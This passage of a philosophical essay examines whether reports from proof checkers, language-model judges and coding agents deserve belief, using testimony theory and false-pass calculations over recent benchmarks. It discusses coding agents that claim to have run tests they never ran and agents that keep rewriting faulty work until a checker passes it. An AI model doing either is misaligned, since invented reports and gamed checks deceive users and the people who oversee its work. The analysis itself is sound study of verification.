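Brandom illustrates the first step with a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to leave. The child can't really mean it, because she doesn't grasp what the words commit her to doing. Sparrow and Flenady regard the third step as close to a consensus. They defend it by arguing that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that we could not tell real remorse from an imitation in something without an expressive face and body. They admit this is controversial, but say their argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not responsible.

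They also remark that ChatGPT can report that red things are not green but cannot stop at a red light. Coding agents have made this less persuasive, since an agent can read a failed test result and hold back a release because of it. But it is still unclear what it would mean to make the agent answer for a bad release, so the third step may still hold even if machines can act on what they print.

The fifth step is the weakest, as Brandom's own example of a trained parrot shows. The parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things, and Brandom allows us to infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks, and accept that a person who watches a machine over time may conclude that its outputs track some fact and form beliefs on that basis. In that case the outputs can be evidence even if nobody vouches for them.

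The listener can't take the parrot's word for anything or refer a challenge back to it. This hardly matters for sample A, whose reader can answer a challenge by having another program recheck the proof. Readers of samples B and C have more need of a person or organisation to stand behind the report.

Sparrow and Flenady think that people can vouch for machines if the community regards them as suitably qualified and well placed to do so. Usually they need some way of telling whether the machine is working properly, but they don't always need to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed it to be reliable. To justify a report when challenged, the person vouching for it must give reasons for relying on the machine. Answering only "the machine said so" is an excuse. The community can also change what it accepts, as courts do with precedents.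 Sparrow and Flenady conclude that vouching can cover over the gap left by a machine's inability to answer for its word, but can never close it.

### The developer

Nobody at the company that built the coding agent wrote sample C. The model can produce such a sentence because it learned from programmers' reports of their own tests, but those programmers answered only for their own work. Reynolds says a language model inherits artifacts of testimonial practice but not testimonial standing.

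Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, discusses an older version of this problem. Google Maps can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no person has ever considered. A thermometer's designer can predict its reading if they know the temperature, but no engineer at Google could predict these directions in the same way. Nickel therefore divides the speaker's role. The system supplies the content of the message, and a person or company supplies its force, meaning what the words are used to do, such as assert or promise.

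Nickel calls this proxy speech and compares it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy wholewheat flour. She chooses the bag, but he answers for the purchase. Nickel tentatively assigns responsibility to whoever deploys a system, who may not be its developer, and expects law and convention to settle serious cases. An airline might try to avoid honoring tickets that its automated system sold too cheaply by saying that the sales did not reflect its intentions. If that excuse worked, nobody would be responsible for what the system said.

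The developer of a proof checker can vouch that the program accepts only proofs that obey the rules. The developer can have good grounds for this from studying the kernel's code and testing it on faulty proofs, but may know nothing about the theorem in a user's file. The developer of a language-model judge can vouch for less. They can measure and publish how often the model's verdicts are right on a set of test cases, but this doesn't show that a particular score of 9/10 is correct. If the user's proofs are unlike the test cases, even the measured accuracy may not apply to them.

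*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) distinguishes grounds from responsibility. A certificate supplies grounds that others can contest, but it does not make anyone responsible, and accepting responsibility does not supply grounds. The paper adds that a system may be able to certify its own computation and still lack grounds for the claim it presents to the public. For example, the developer of a proof checker can stand behind the computation without knowing whether the user stated the right theorem.

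### The person who publishes the check

Suppose a mathematician posts a formal proof online and writes that Lean accepts it. She vouches that the checker was run on the file she posted and accepted it, which she can know because she ran it herself. If she also names the theorem, she vouches that the formal statement expresses it. She can know that too, without having followed the proof, if she has read the statement and the definitions behind it, which may be far shorter than the proof.

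A reader who suspects a bug in the kernel is like Hinchman's man who doubts the watch. The mathematician has no reason to feel slighted, since the reader doubts her instrument, not her. But she would be at fault if she knew of the bug and kept quiet. Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?* makes this point with Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours are said to have used his regular habits as a clock. Kant would not let his neighbours down by oversleeping, even if it made them late. But if a neighbour asks him the time and he reads it from a watch he knows is unreliable, without warning her, she can rightly resent it.

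Someone who publishes a language model's review is responsible for more than someone who publishes a proof checker's result. The publisher can easily know how many reviews they requested and whether the prompt told the model that the proof was correct, which readers usually can't. It is therefore reasonable to treat a published score as carrying the publisher's assurance that they didn't request ten reviews and publish only the best one. The publisher still can't vouch that the score is right without independent grounds for thinking so.

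### The institution that certifies it

A journal, an auditor or a community like Lean's may also certify a result, vouching that its members followed some procedure and that the work met the standard. No one member has to know everything, because one can compare the formal statement with the theorem while another reruns the checker. The institution can also keep records and withdraw the certificate if someone later finds a mistake.

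But an institution can know only what its procedure would reveal. Nickel describes the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, much of whose work turned out in 2011 to rest on fraudulent data. Journals had vetted the work, and colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud believed him. Nickel uses the case to argue against assurance views, because Stapel's assurances had an excellent pedigree and were still false. Nickel thinks science needs independent checks, which leave assurance a much smaller role. Similarly, an auditor who collects signed certificates that the tests passed, without looking at any logs, knows only that people signed them.

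### Is responsibility needed at all?

One reply to the testimony gap is that knowledge doesn't require anyone to be responsible. Kant's neighbours could learn the time from his habits, although he never told them the time. Jennifer Lackey makes a similar objection to assurance views in general. She argues that an assurance from an untrustworthy speaker gives us no reason to believe what they say, and if we already have reason to think the speaker trustworthy, we don't need the assurance.

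Miranda Fricker concedes much of this. She agrees that the background reasons already permit the hearer to believe, and says that the assurance adds a further reason but can't make up for their absence. A dentist who starts up the drill and then says "I really am a qualified dentist, you know" would reassure few patients.

This seems to me to be the right answer to the fifth step, but it underestimates what responsibility does in practice.

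Nickel points out that speakers who expect to be held to account will try to say only what they can justify, which makes their statements more reliable. A coding agent may have no such concern, but the company that sells it does if customers leave or demand refunds when an agent invents a test result. So even if users can learn from reports without anyone's assurance, those reports may be reliable partly because someone has to answer for them. How strong this effect is among AI companies is an empirical question.

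A person who vouches can also take the listener's needs into account. In an example that Nickel adapts, Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still edible, and a device that reads Serena's thoughts shows that she believes they are. But Henrik has recently had food poisoning, so his standards may be stricter than hers. If Serena knows about his illness and tells him the leftovers are fine, she takes responsibility for their meeting his standards. Similarly, an engineer who vouches for software can consider where it will run, whereas a test suite gives the same result whether the software is for a school project or a hospital.

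Another reply is that a company can testify, so there is always a speaker. Miranda Fricker argues that groups can testify through what Margaret Gilbert calls joint commitment, in which several people commit to doing something as a single body. A research team, for example, can jointly commit to being trustworthy on the subject of its report. Townsend (2020), in *Trust and commitment in collective testimony*, agrees that groups can testify but thinks that the speaker commits primarily to the truth of what it says, and that its commitment to being trustworthy derives from this.

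On either account, the commitment concerns a particular matter, and nobody at an AI company has considered whether this user's 412 tests passed. The company could commit itself in advance to whatever its agent says, which would give the user someone to complain to. But the company still wouldn't know whether the tests had passed, so its commitment would work like insurance, which pays for a loss without showing that the loss is unlikely.

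Petruzella offers a way to resist the argument at an earlier point. In a paper mainly about how people treat AI systems' claims about their inner states, Petruzella also draws on Brandom, arguing that if we treat outputs as claims that someone can challenge and retract, we have already entered a practice in which claims carry commitments. Perhaps, then, the agent can answer for itself. However, Sparrow and Flenady explain that Brandom thinks responsibility depends on mutual recognition between agents who hold one another to account. A user can get an agent to apologise and run the tests, which is useful, but this doesn't show that the agent recognises anyone's authority or will be more careful next time.

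### If nobody ran the tests

Suppose Maya, a developer at a small firm, gives a coding agent a job. The agent finishes with sample C, "I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass", and Maya emails a client to say that all 412 tests pass. The client installs the software and it fails. The log shows that the agent never ran the suite.

If Sparrow and Flenady are right, it makes no sense to blame the agent for its false statement. Engineers need to fix the flaw that let the agent produce the statement without a test run.

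Although the company that makes the agent could not have known about this particular sentence, it could have known that agents sometimes report checks that never happened, since *AgentSWE* and other studies have recorded such reports. The company is at fault if it advertised the agent's reports as dependable without measuring how often they are false. It may also be at fault if it could easily have made the software attach the test printout to the report but didn't. A clear warning to check the log would shift some of the blame to Maya, but less if the log were hard to find or read.

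Maya told the client that the tests had passed, and the client can hold her to it. She could have opened the log, so "the agent said so" explains her mistake without justifying her claim. If she had written "the agent reports that all 412 tests pass", she would have vouched only that the report existed, which was true. Even then, the client might fairly complain if Maya knew that the agent's reports were often wrong and didn't mention it, as Kant's neighbour could complain about the watch.

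Maya's firm may also have issued a certificate saying it had tested the software. In that case, the firm is at fault if its procedure allowed someone to sign without seeing a printout, but much less so if the procedure required a printout and someone forged one. If the firm made Maya sign for fifty agents a day without giving her access to their logs, blaming her would be unjust. She would be in the position that Sparrow and Flenady warn about, answering for claims she could not check.

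Now suppose the client runs the suite afterwards and all 412 tests pass. The failure had some other cause, and what Maya wrote was true. The agent's statement that it had run the suite was still false, and Maya had no printout to support what she told the client. Moran distinguishes believing what one says from having the justification that one's words imply. Maya sincerely believed what she wrote but lacked that justification, so the client could still object that she had vouched for a test result nobody had obtained.

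## What would a reductionist need before believing a report?

When Maya told her client that all 412 tests had passed, she was relying only on the agent's report. A reductionist would say that she needed positive reasons to believe it, regardless of who was responsible for the report. Reductionists disagree about whether these reasons must concern testimony in general or only the particular source. We can state the requirement fairly precisely for machine reports, because a checker returns the same few verdicts so often that people can count how many are wrong.

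### Hume's argument from experience

The classic argument comes from a discussion of miracles in David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume thinks we learn about matters of fact only from experience, by finding that some things regularly go together. This includes witnesses' reports and the events they describe. Nothing in a report itself guarantees that the event took place. We believe witnesses because we have found that the facts usually match what they say. We have also learned from experience that this is because people tend to have fairly good memories, prefer telling the truth, and feel shame when caught lying.

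For Hume, a belief should be only as strong as the record behind it. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave us in doubt, while a hundred against one make us fairly confident. We have also learned to be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they claim, hesitate, or insist too forcefully.

This argument doesn't require the source to be a person. Hume believes a witness for the same kind of reason that we believe a thermometer, so it matters little to his argument whether sample A, "accepts, exit code 0", counts as testimony. But we can't judge a proof checker or a language model by what we have learned about memory, honesty and shame in people, so a reader needs a separate track record for each.

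The record must also cover the right kind of report, and Hume doesn't explain how to sort reports into kinds. A language-model judge might have an excellent record on school algebra and a poor one on research mathematics. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a model may do well on some tasks and fail on similar ones, and its users may not notice when they have moved from one to the other. They argue that a user needs adequate grounds for relying on the particular output, which a good average does not supply. Hume could reply that the user should consult a narrower record, but narrower records contain fewer cases, and the narrowest record for a proof of a new theorem contains none.

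### Fricker's local version

Elizabeth Fricker is a reductionist who doesn't think hearers need evidence about testimony as a whole. In *Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994), she responds to this argument for anti-reductionism:

1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. Hearers generally cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy.
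4. So hearers have that right.

Fricker agrees that nobody could show that most testimony is true without relying on testimony, but she argues that a hearer only needs evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. Knowing that most testimony is true wouldn't be enough, since this statement might be an exception. It isn't necessary either, since we can reasonably believe a notoriously inaccurate person about what she had for breakfast.

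Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if the speaker makes it sincerely and is competent on the matter. A speaker is competent if the statement would be true were she to assert it sincerely on that occasion. Competence has to be a fact about the speaker, because otherwise anyone who already knew that a proof was valid could call a referee competent merely for agreeing. Fricker wants to keep the hearer's independent evidence for a claim separate from the evidence that the speaker's word provides.

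For Sample C, "I ran the test suite and all 412 tests pass", the question of sincerity becomes whether the sentence came from a real test run, and the question of competence becomes whether the tests would have failed if the code were faulty.

According to Fricker, hearers may assume without investigating that a speaker is sincere, unless there are signs of deceit. They may also assume competence on everyday matters, such as the speaker's own name or a familiar object in front of her. On harder subjects, they need to know something about the speaker's abilities. Throughout, they must monitor the speaker, in the sense that they would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any. Much of this happens unconsciously, and afterwards a hearer may only be able to say that the speaker seemed perfectly normal.

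These default assumptions depend on facts about people. Fricker says that hearers could not assume sincerity in a community where apparently sincere statements were often lies. So whether readers may make similar assumptions about a type of program depends on how such programs behave. The validity of a long proof is far from an everyday matter, so a reader would need specific evidence of the speaker's competence even if the speaker were human.

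### Monitoring a source with no demeanour

A hearer can listen for hesitation in a friend's voice but not in a language model's printed verdict. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies Fricker's account to these models and finds little to monitor, since they have no body language and no obvious reason either to lie or to be honest. DuVall adds that they always produce an answer, whereas a person who sometimes declines to give an opinion is more credible when she does give one. The claim that models always answer is overstated, since they sometimes decline. DuVall concludes that we couldn't tell if a model were sincere and competent, so it can't be a credible testifier in ordinary exchanges, though it may be a credible expert in some fields.

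The lack of demeanour may not matter so much. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker discusses experiments in which people generally do badly at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour. Fricker replies that the experiments don't show that hearers are bad at detecting lies in everyday life, where they can use what they know about the speaker and the situation. If so, people already rely on much besides demeanour. The nearest thing to demeanour in a language model is a confident style. Karnatak and colleagues cite research showing that users may treat this style as a sign of credibility even when it doesn't reflect accuracy.

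The later paper also describes what monitoring must achieve without mentioning the speaker's manner. If knowledge requires reliability, a hearer needs an "effective filter" that would block every false report she might easily encounter. The filter may work unconsciously. Whether it is effective depends on her surroundings, and any filter is effective where she could not easily encounter a false report. A firm could therefore help its staff by withholding any agent's report that arrives without a test printout, even if the staff became no better at spotting false ones.

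For a machine's reports, monitoring might include:

- comparing a random sample of an agent's reports with its logs;
- asking a judge about the same proof again, with the request worded differently;
- slipping a proof with a known fault into the normal queue to see whether the judge catches it.

These checks can meet Fricker's requirement, because a reader who made them regularly would probably notice if the source became untrustworthy.

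Fricker thinks that an explanation of why a speaker said something is a better basis for judging a report than the speaker's track record. In a footnote, she mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the person who has always fed it, until that person kills it. The chicken would have done better to work out what the person intended. A reader can explain that a proof checker accepts valid proofs because it applies the rules to every step, and this explanation also covers theorems that nobody has tried before. No such explanation exists for a language-model judge, so its reader must rely more on its track record.

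Relying only on a source's track record is close to what Fricker calls a "barometer" approach, learning which sounds go with which states of the world without treating the source as an agent. She doesn't count this as testimony, and she doubts that anyone could learn much from human speech that way, because people say too many different things. The approach is more promising for a judge that has given the same verdict thousands of times.

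### The requirement in numbers

A useful record of a checker contains both the share of sound work it passes and the share of faulty work it passes, called the false-pass rate. Iizuka's model of a recipient who filters reports used a single probability for true and false statements, but a checker can be much better at passing sound work than at rejecting faulty work.

The reader also needs a prior, the probability that the work is sound before the report arrives. It is easiest to express this as odds, the probability that the work is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty. A prior of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. When the checker reports a pass, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

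posterior odds = prior odds × (pass rate on sound work / false-pass rate)

Suppose a checker receives 1,000 proofs, of which 800 are sound. It passes 98% of the sound proofs, or 784. If its false-pass rate is 0.10, it also passes 20 of the 200 faulty ones. So 784 of the 804 passed proofs are sound, or about 97.5%. The formula gives the same answer, since the odds are 4 × 0.98 / 0.10 = 39.2, which is a probability of 39.2 / 40.2. The table shows the results for other false-pass rates.

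| False-pass rate | Faulty proofs passed, out of 200 | Pass rate on sound work / false-pass rate | Probability that a passed proof is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 98 | 0.997 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 9.8 | 0.975 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 180 | 1.09 | 0.81 |

In the bottom row, the report raises the probability only from 0.80 to 0.81, although the checker passes nearly all sound work.

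Tuning work to pass the checker can produce a false-pass rate as high as 0.90. Suppose a checker passes only 10% of faulty proofs, and an agent keeps rewriting each faulty proof until the checker passes it. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, about 90% of the faulty proofs will have passed within 22 attempts. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers who train a model to earn high scores from a judge may also teach it to produce the kinds of faults that the judge misses.

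In *FeatureArc*, knowing that an agent's own last test run had passed multiplied the odds of passing the hidden tests by only about 1.1, roughly the same as in the bottom row.

The false-pass rate a reader can accept depends on the prior. To be 99% sure after a pass, a reader with a prior of 0.8 needs a rate of about 4% or less, and a reader with a prior of 0.5 needs about 1% or less. Suppose a stranger submits a proof of a famous open problem, and the reader gives it one chance in a thousand of being sound. With a false-pass rate of 1%, a pass raises that probability to only about 9%. To be 99% sure, the reader would need a checker that passes no more than about one in 100,000 faulty proofs.

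Hume makes a similar point about miracles. He says that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be an even greater miracle. Likewise, a pass makes it more likely than not that the proof is sound only if, beforehand, the proof was more likely to be sound and pass than to be faulty and pass. Hume subtracts the weaker evidence from the stronger, while the formula multiplies probabilities, but in both cases a less likely claim needs more reliable testimony.

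The formula also separates Fricker's two kinds of evidence. The prior represents what the reader already knew about the work, and the ratio of the two rates represents what the report adds. Fricker advises against lowering our estimate of a speaker's trustworthiness just because the claim is incredible. Similarly, a surprising theorem should lower the reader's prior but not change the checker's rates, unless proofs of surprising theorems are harder to check. Two readers with different priors can therefore agree on how much evidence a report provides.

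A second checker helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such checkers each have a false-pass rate of 0.10 and both pass a proof, the probability that it is sound rises to about 0.997. But if the second checker passes exactly the same proofs as the first, its report adds no evidence.

### Why overall agreement is not enough

Developers often describe a judge by how often it agrees with human experts. This figure combines the two rates, so it can hide a high false-pass rate. Imagine that two judges review the same 1,000 proofs, and that human experts have correctly identified 800 as sound and 200 as faulty:

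- The lenient judge passes 98% of the sound proofs and 50% of the faulty ones. It agrees with the experts on 784 + 100 = 884 proofs.
- The strict judge passes 86% of the sound proofs and 2% of the faulty ones. It agrees with the experts on 688 + 196 = 884 proofs.

Both judges agree with the experts 88.4% of the time. But a proof that the lenient judge passes has an 89% chance of being sound, compared with over 99% for the strict judge. The lenient judge might suit an author who wants to avoid needless rejections, but someone who has to rely on the proof would prefer the strict one.

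Agreement also depends on how much of the work in the test is sound. If 95% of the proofs were sound, the lenient judge would agree with the experts on about 96% of them while still passing half the faulty ones. A program that passed everything would agree on 95%. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, suggests that a user who learns from a company's advertisement that its app is 98% accurate may gain a reason to believe the app, provided the user trusts the company. For a verification report, that reason could be worthless, because a program that never rejected anything would be 98% accurate if 98% of the work in the company's test was sound.

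Developers may accept more errors of one kind to avoid the other. Grindrod describes a system for detecting cancer in tissue samples whose designers made sure it would rarely miss a cancer but took much less care to avoid false alarms, a sensible choice in medicine. A company that sells a reviewing tool might instead worry more about annoying customers with false alarms than about passing a few faults.

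The experts may also be wrong. If a polished but faulty proof fools both the experts and the judge, the test counts their agreement as a success, even though it comes from a shared weakness.

### Measuring the rate with planted errors

To measure a false-pass rate, testers need work that they know is faulty. The simplest way to get it is to take proofs that people have already checked thoroughly and change something in each so that it no longer works. Testers must confirm that each change breaks the proof, since some changes, such as deleting a redundant remark, do no harm. They then mix in unaltered proofs, because otherwise a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score, and count how many of each kind the checker passes.

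Programmers do something similar in mutation testing, where they deliberately put small bugs into a program and run its test suite. If someone changes a plus sign to a minus sign in the billing code and all 412 tests still pass, the client can learn little about billing from the suite.

Suppose the testers plant errors in 300 proofs and the checker catches them all. Its false-pass rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. When a checker misses nothing, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so 30 errors give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. If the checker had missed three of the 300, the bound would be about 2.6%.

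This calculation assumes that the planted errors are independent samples of the kind of error the testers care about. Three hundred copies of the same sign mistake mostly test whether the checker can spot that one mistake. Planted errors also tend to be local, such as a missing condition or a wrong number, because those are easy to make. An author's own mistakes can be different, such as misunderstanding a definition and applying that misunderstanding consistently, so that no single line looks wrong.

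Ordinary planted errors are a particularly poor guide to a checker's reliability when an agent has rewritten its work until the checker passed it. A checker that wrongly passes a faulty proof 1% of the time would pass about 20% of faulty proofs within 22 independent attempts. To estimate the rate for such work, testers would have to let an agent try to get faulty proofs past the checker and count how often it succeeds.

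### Other reasons for relying on a program

Readers don't have to rely on error rates alone. Grindrod calls beliefs formed from a machine-learning algorithm's output "computational beliefs", such as the belief, based on Google Maps, that there is a traffic jam. He argues that their justification reduces to more basic sources. Seeing the output on a screen justifies only the belief that the app displays it. The algorithm does most of the inferring, so that reasoning isn't the user's own. Grindrod also denies that the output is testimony. He classes the user's belief as instrument-based and holds that it needs support from beliefs about the instrument's reliability.

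Grindrod gives the example of an app that appears on Bertrand's phone and claims to tell him who has read his articles and whether they liked them. It gives no information about how it works, how accurate it is or who made it. If it reports that someone in California was unimpressed, it seems wrong for Bertrand to believe it by default. Much the same would apply to Sample B, "No errors found, 9/10", if it came from an unfamiliar website.

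Users can get the missing reasons by finding over time that an app is usually right, hearing from a friend that it is reliable, or inferring that its makers wouldn't have released it otherwise. They don't need to go through this reasoning every time they look at the app, as long as their other beliefs support their reliance on it. A coding agent's release is weak evidence that its reports are reliable, because companies evidently release agents whose reports are often wrong, as Yang and colleagues found.

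Grindrod also suggests that apps are easier to assess than people because their behaviour is more stable and they don't intend to mislead. That is true of a fixed version of a proof checker. But the company behind a language-model judge may replace the model without users noticing, and the old model's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, consider how scientists can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations they can't follow step by step. They call a process opaque to someone who can't access and survey every step of the justification it provides. A program that prints "hello world" need not be opaque to someone who understands the computer's circuits, but no human could survey every step of a typical simulation. If justification required surveying every step, scientists could hardly ever be justified in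 believing simulation results.

Their answer is computational reliabilism. It adapts process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Because nobody can survey the steps, evidence of reliability has to come from outside the process. Durán and Formanek name four sources, which we can apply to a language-model judge:

- **Verification and validation.** Testers check that the software runs as designed and compare its verdicts with known answers, for instance by planting errors.
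- **Robustness analysis.** They see whether a verdict stays the same when they change something irrelevant, such as the name of the proof's author.
- **A history of successes and failures.** They keep a record of earlier uses, including the unsuccessful ones.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who understand both the subject and the software decide which tasks the judge is suitable for.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) calls such things reliability indicators. Under its working definition, a reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and people have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of diverse indicators. The first condition alone would be too weak, because if 80% of proofs are sound, a program that passes every proof is right 80% of the time. The second condition should exclude that program, since any serious attempt at validation would expose it.

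It is unclear whether computational reliabilism is a form of reductionism. On a purely reliabilist view, someone who believes a reliable checker is justified even if they know nothing about its record. Critics object that the belief isn't rational if the person has no idea the process is reliable. *Beyond transparency* says that we gain justification by identifying the indicators, which is closer to what a reductionist wants. But if it is enough for experts to identify them, an ordinary reader could be justified without meeting Fricker's requirement. To meet it, the reader would also need some reason to think the experts had identified the indicators.

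### When the reasons are themselves reports

C. A. J. Coady objects to reductionism on the grounds that people haven't checked nearly enough for themselves. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he points out that most of us have never surveyed the world's geography or made the observations that show the stars are immensely far away. We can't check testimony in general against the facts if we know most of the facts from testimony.

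The objection applies with some force to machine reports. Suppose a reader believes a judge because its developer has published a false-pass rate of 2%. To get that figure, the developer may have asked another language model to decide which of the judge's verdicts were right, used a script to count the results, and had a third model write the summary. The reader would then be relying on several other reports as evidence for believing the judge's.

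Strict reductionism, as Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) define it in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, requires non-testimonial reasons for believing a report, and few readers have them. Readers could treat machine outputs as instrument readings rather than testimony. That would satisfy the wording of the definition, but they would still need a reason to trust each instrument, and one uncalibrated instrument can't show that another is accurate.

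Fricker replies to Coady that a hearer doesn't have to justify all their beliefs from testimony at once. Everyone learned a language and much of what they know as a child by simply believing other people, and nobody can start again without what they learned that way. Fricker counts evidence about a speaker as non-circular if it doesn't depend on that speaker's own testimony. So a reader may believe a checker's report because a trusted colleague tested the checker, but not because the checker printed that it was reliable.

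This is a good reply when the supporting source really is separate. Two people are clearly different speakers, but two language models may have learned from the same text, or one may be an updated version of the other. Suppose a judge passes 100 of 200 faulty proofs, a true false-pass rate of 50%. A second model, which tends to miss the same errors, audits the judge's verdicts. It recognises all 100 of the faulty proofs that the judge rejected, but only 20 of those that the judge passed. The audit therefore counts 120 faulty proofs, of which the judge passed 20, and reports a false-pass rate of about 17%.

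Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever planted them knows they are there without asking another model. A reader with enough mathematics could plant errors in 30 textbook proofs and give them to the judge. If the judge caught every error, the 95% upper bound on its false-pass rate would be just under 10% for errors of that kind. Even at that bound, a proof that passed would have a probability of about 0.976 of being sound, given a prior of 0.8 and a pass rate of 0.98 on sound work.

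The reader would still be relying on the textbook for the original proofs, so this wouldn't satisfy the strict reductionist. It would satisfy Fricker, since none of the evidence depends on the judge's own word. Readers without the necessary mathematics could rely on someone else's test if they had some reason to think the tester was honest and knew how to run it.

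## How far does their record support believing language models that check work?

Anyone who wants positive reasons for believing sample B, "No errors found, 9/10", needs to know how often the model that wrote it approves faulty work. Researchers measured this, or something close to it, several times in 2025 and 2026, mostly on mathematical proofs. The results depend heavily on the task. Language models are good at checking whether a final answer matches a known one, but much worse at judging whether a long argument in ordinary mathematical prose is valid.

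### False passes on difficult proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems, some from doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof to the end and decided whether it was valid, distinguishing errors that break the argument from slips that a small correction would fix. The researchers then had a range of models check the proofs, giving them the problem but no reference solution, and averaged the results over four runs.

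The table shows four of the models. The last two columns apply the odds formula for readers who gave the proof a 50% or an 80% chance of being valid before seeing the verdict.

| Model | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs passed (false-pass rate) | Chance that a passed proof is valid, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% | 92% |
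| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 73% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 65% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% | 86% |

A pass from Claude Opus 4.8 therefore raises an undecided reader's confidence that a proof is valid only from 50% to 61%. GPT-5.5 is a better checker for someone who has to rely on the proof, although it rejected about one valid proof in five.

These rates are probably higher than the rates for ordinary work. To find informative cases, Kong and colleagues had a smaller model check each proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. This removed many obviously good or bad proofs, so the rates don't include a judge's correct verdicts on them. But people often consult a judge because a proof is hard to assess, and an agent that has polished its work until it looks right will tend to produce hard cases. The table covers particular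 models in mid-2026, and the companies have since released newer ones, which may do better.

Of 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 passed, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and 25 had structural faults, such as a missing part. When it rejected valid proofs, it was nearly always because it was too strict, for example about omissions that are conventional in written mathematics.

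A judge can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that agreed well enough with the experts' analysis. Kong and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to compare the explanations with that analysis, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time on this task. When gpt-oss-120b judged the proofs on its own, it passed 61.3% of the invalid ones. Comparing an explanation with an expert's notes is much easier than finding the error, so a model's excellent record at comparing explanations is little reason to rely on it to find errors.

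Repeating a check helps, but less than one might hope. Kong and colleagues trained their own judge and had it pass a proof only if all eight of its separate runs passed it. On 94 proofs kept out of its training, this lowered the false-pass rate from 23% to 15%. If the runs had made mistakes independently and all the invalid proofs had been equally hard, fewer than one in 100,000 invalid proofs would have passed all eight. The runs evidently tended to miss the same errors, so eight favourable reviews from one model are only slightly better evidence than a single review.

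### Agreement, precision and repeatability

Many studies don't report a false-pass rate. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how closely models' marks matched those of experts. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that experts marked from 0 to 7. Their main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large differences between marks much more than small ones.

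Two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. Even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, all 14 models stayed below 0.70, a threshold that Ospanov and colleagues borrowed from educational testing. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53. That lower figure is more relevant to someone who asks a model to review a new proof, because new theorems don't come with marking schemes.

Some models also gave marks that were too high, even with the marking scheme. Marks from a single run of Gemini 3 Pro were on average 1.35 points too high, and Kimi K2.5's were 2.24 points too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were on average 0.69 points too low. Subtracting the average error, as a reader could with Iizuka's fast clock, would not help much here because the errors vary so much from one solution to the next. Gemini's typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) was 2.5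 points on a seven-point scale, and would still be about 2.1 points after subtracting 1.35 from every mark.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the results by having the model write a defence of each possible mark and then repeatedly rate these defences, devoting more attempts to the promising ones. This reduced Gemini's average over-marking to 0.34 points and raised its kappa to 0.63. The procedure needs a correct solution for comparison, so it can't be used on the first proof of a theorem.

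Other researchers report precision, the share of passed proofs that are correct. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three cheap models on 1,000 olympiad proofs that people had already graded. The models had a correct proof and a marking guide. When all three had to agree before a proof passed, precision was 0.855, so about one passed proof in seven was faulty. Grayzel recommends requiring unanimity when false passes have serious consequences. In a smaller comparison, two of the cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as far more expensive ones.

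Precision is the share of passed proofs that are sound, which is what a reader wants to know, but a measured precision applies only to collections of proofs like the one in the test. Suppose a judge passes 80% of sound proofs and has a precision of 0.855. If half of the proofs in the test were sound, the judge passed about 14% of the unsound ones. If 80% were sound, it passed about 54% of the unsound ones. A reader whose own proofs are less often sound than those in the test should expect lower precision from the same judge.

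*LemmaBench* (2026) reports a comparable figure for research-level mathematics. Models tried to prove lemmas, the intermediate results on which larger proofs depend, and human experts upheld between 67% and 83% of the proofs that a language-model judge had accepted. Even at 83%, the chance that ten accepted proofs were all good would be about 16%, assuming that the errors were independent, so a mathematician who built on ten accepted lemmas would probably be relying on at least one bad proof.

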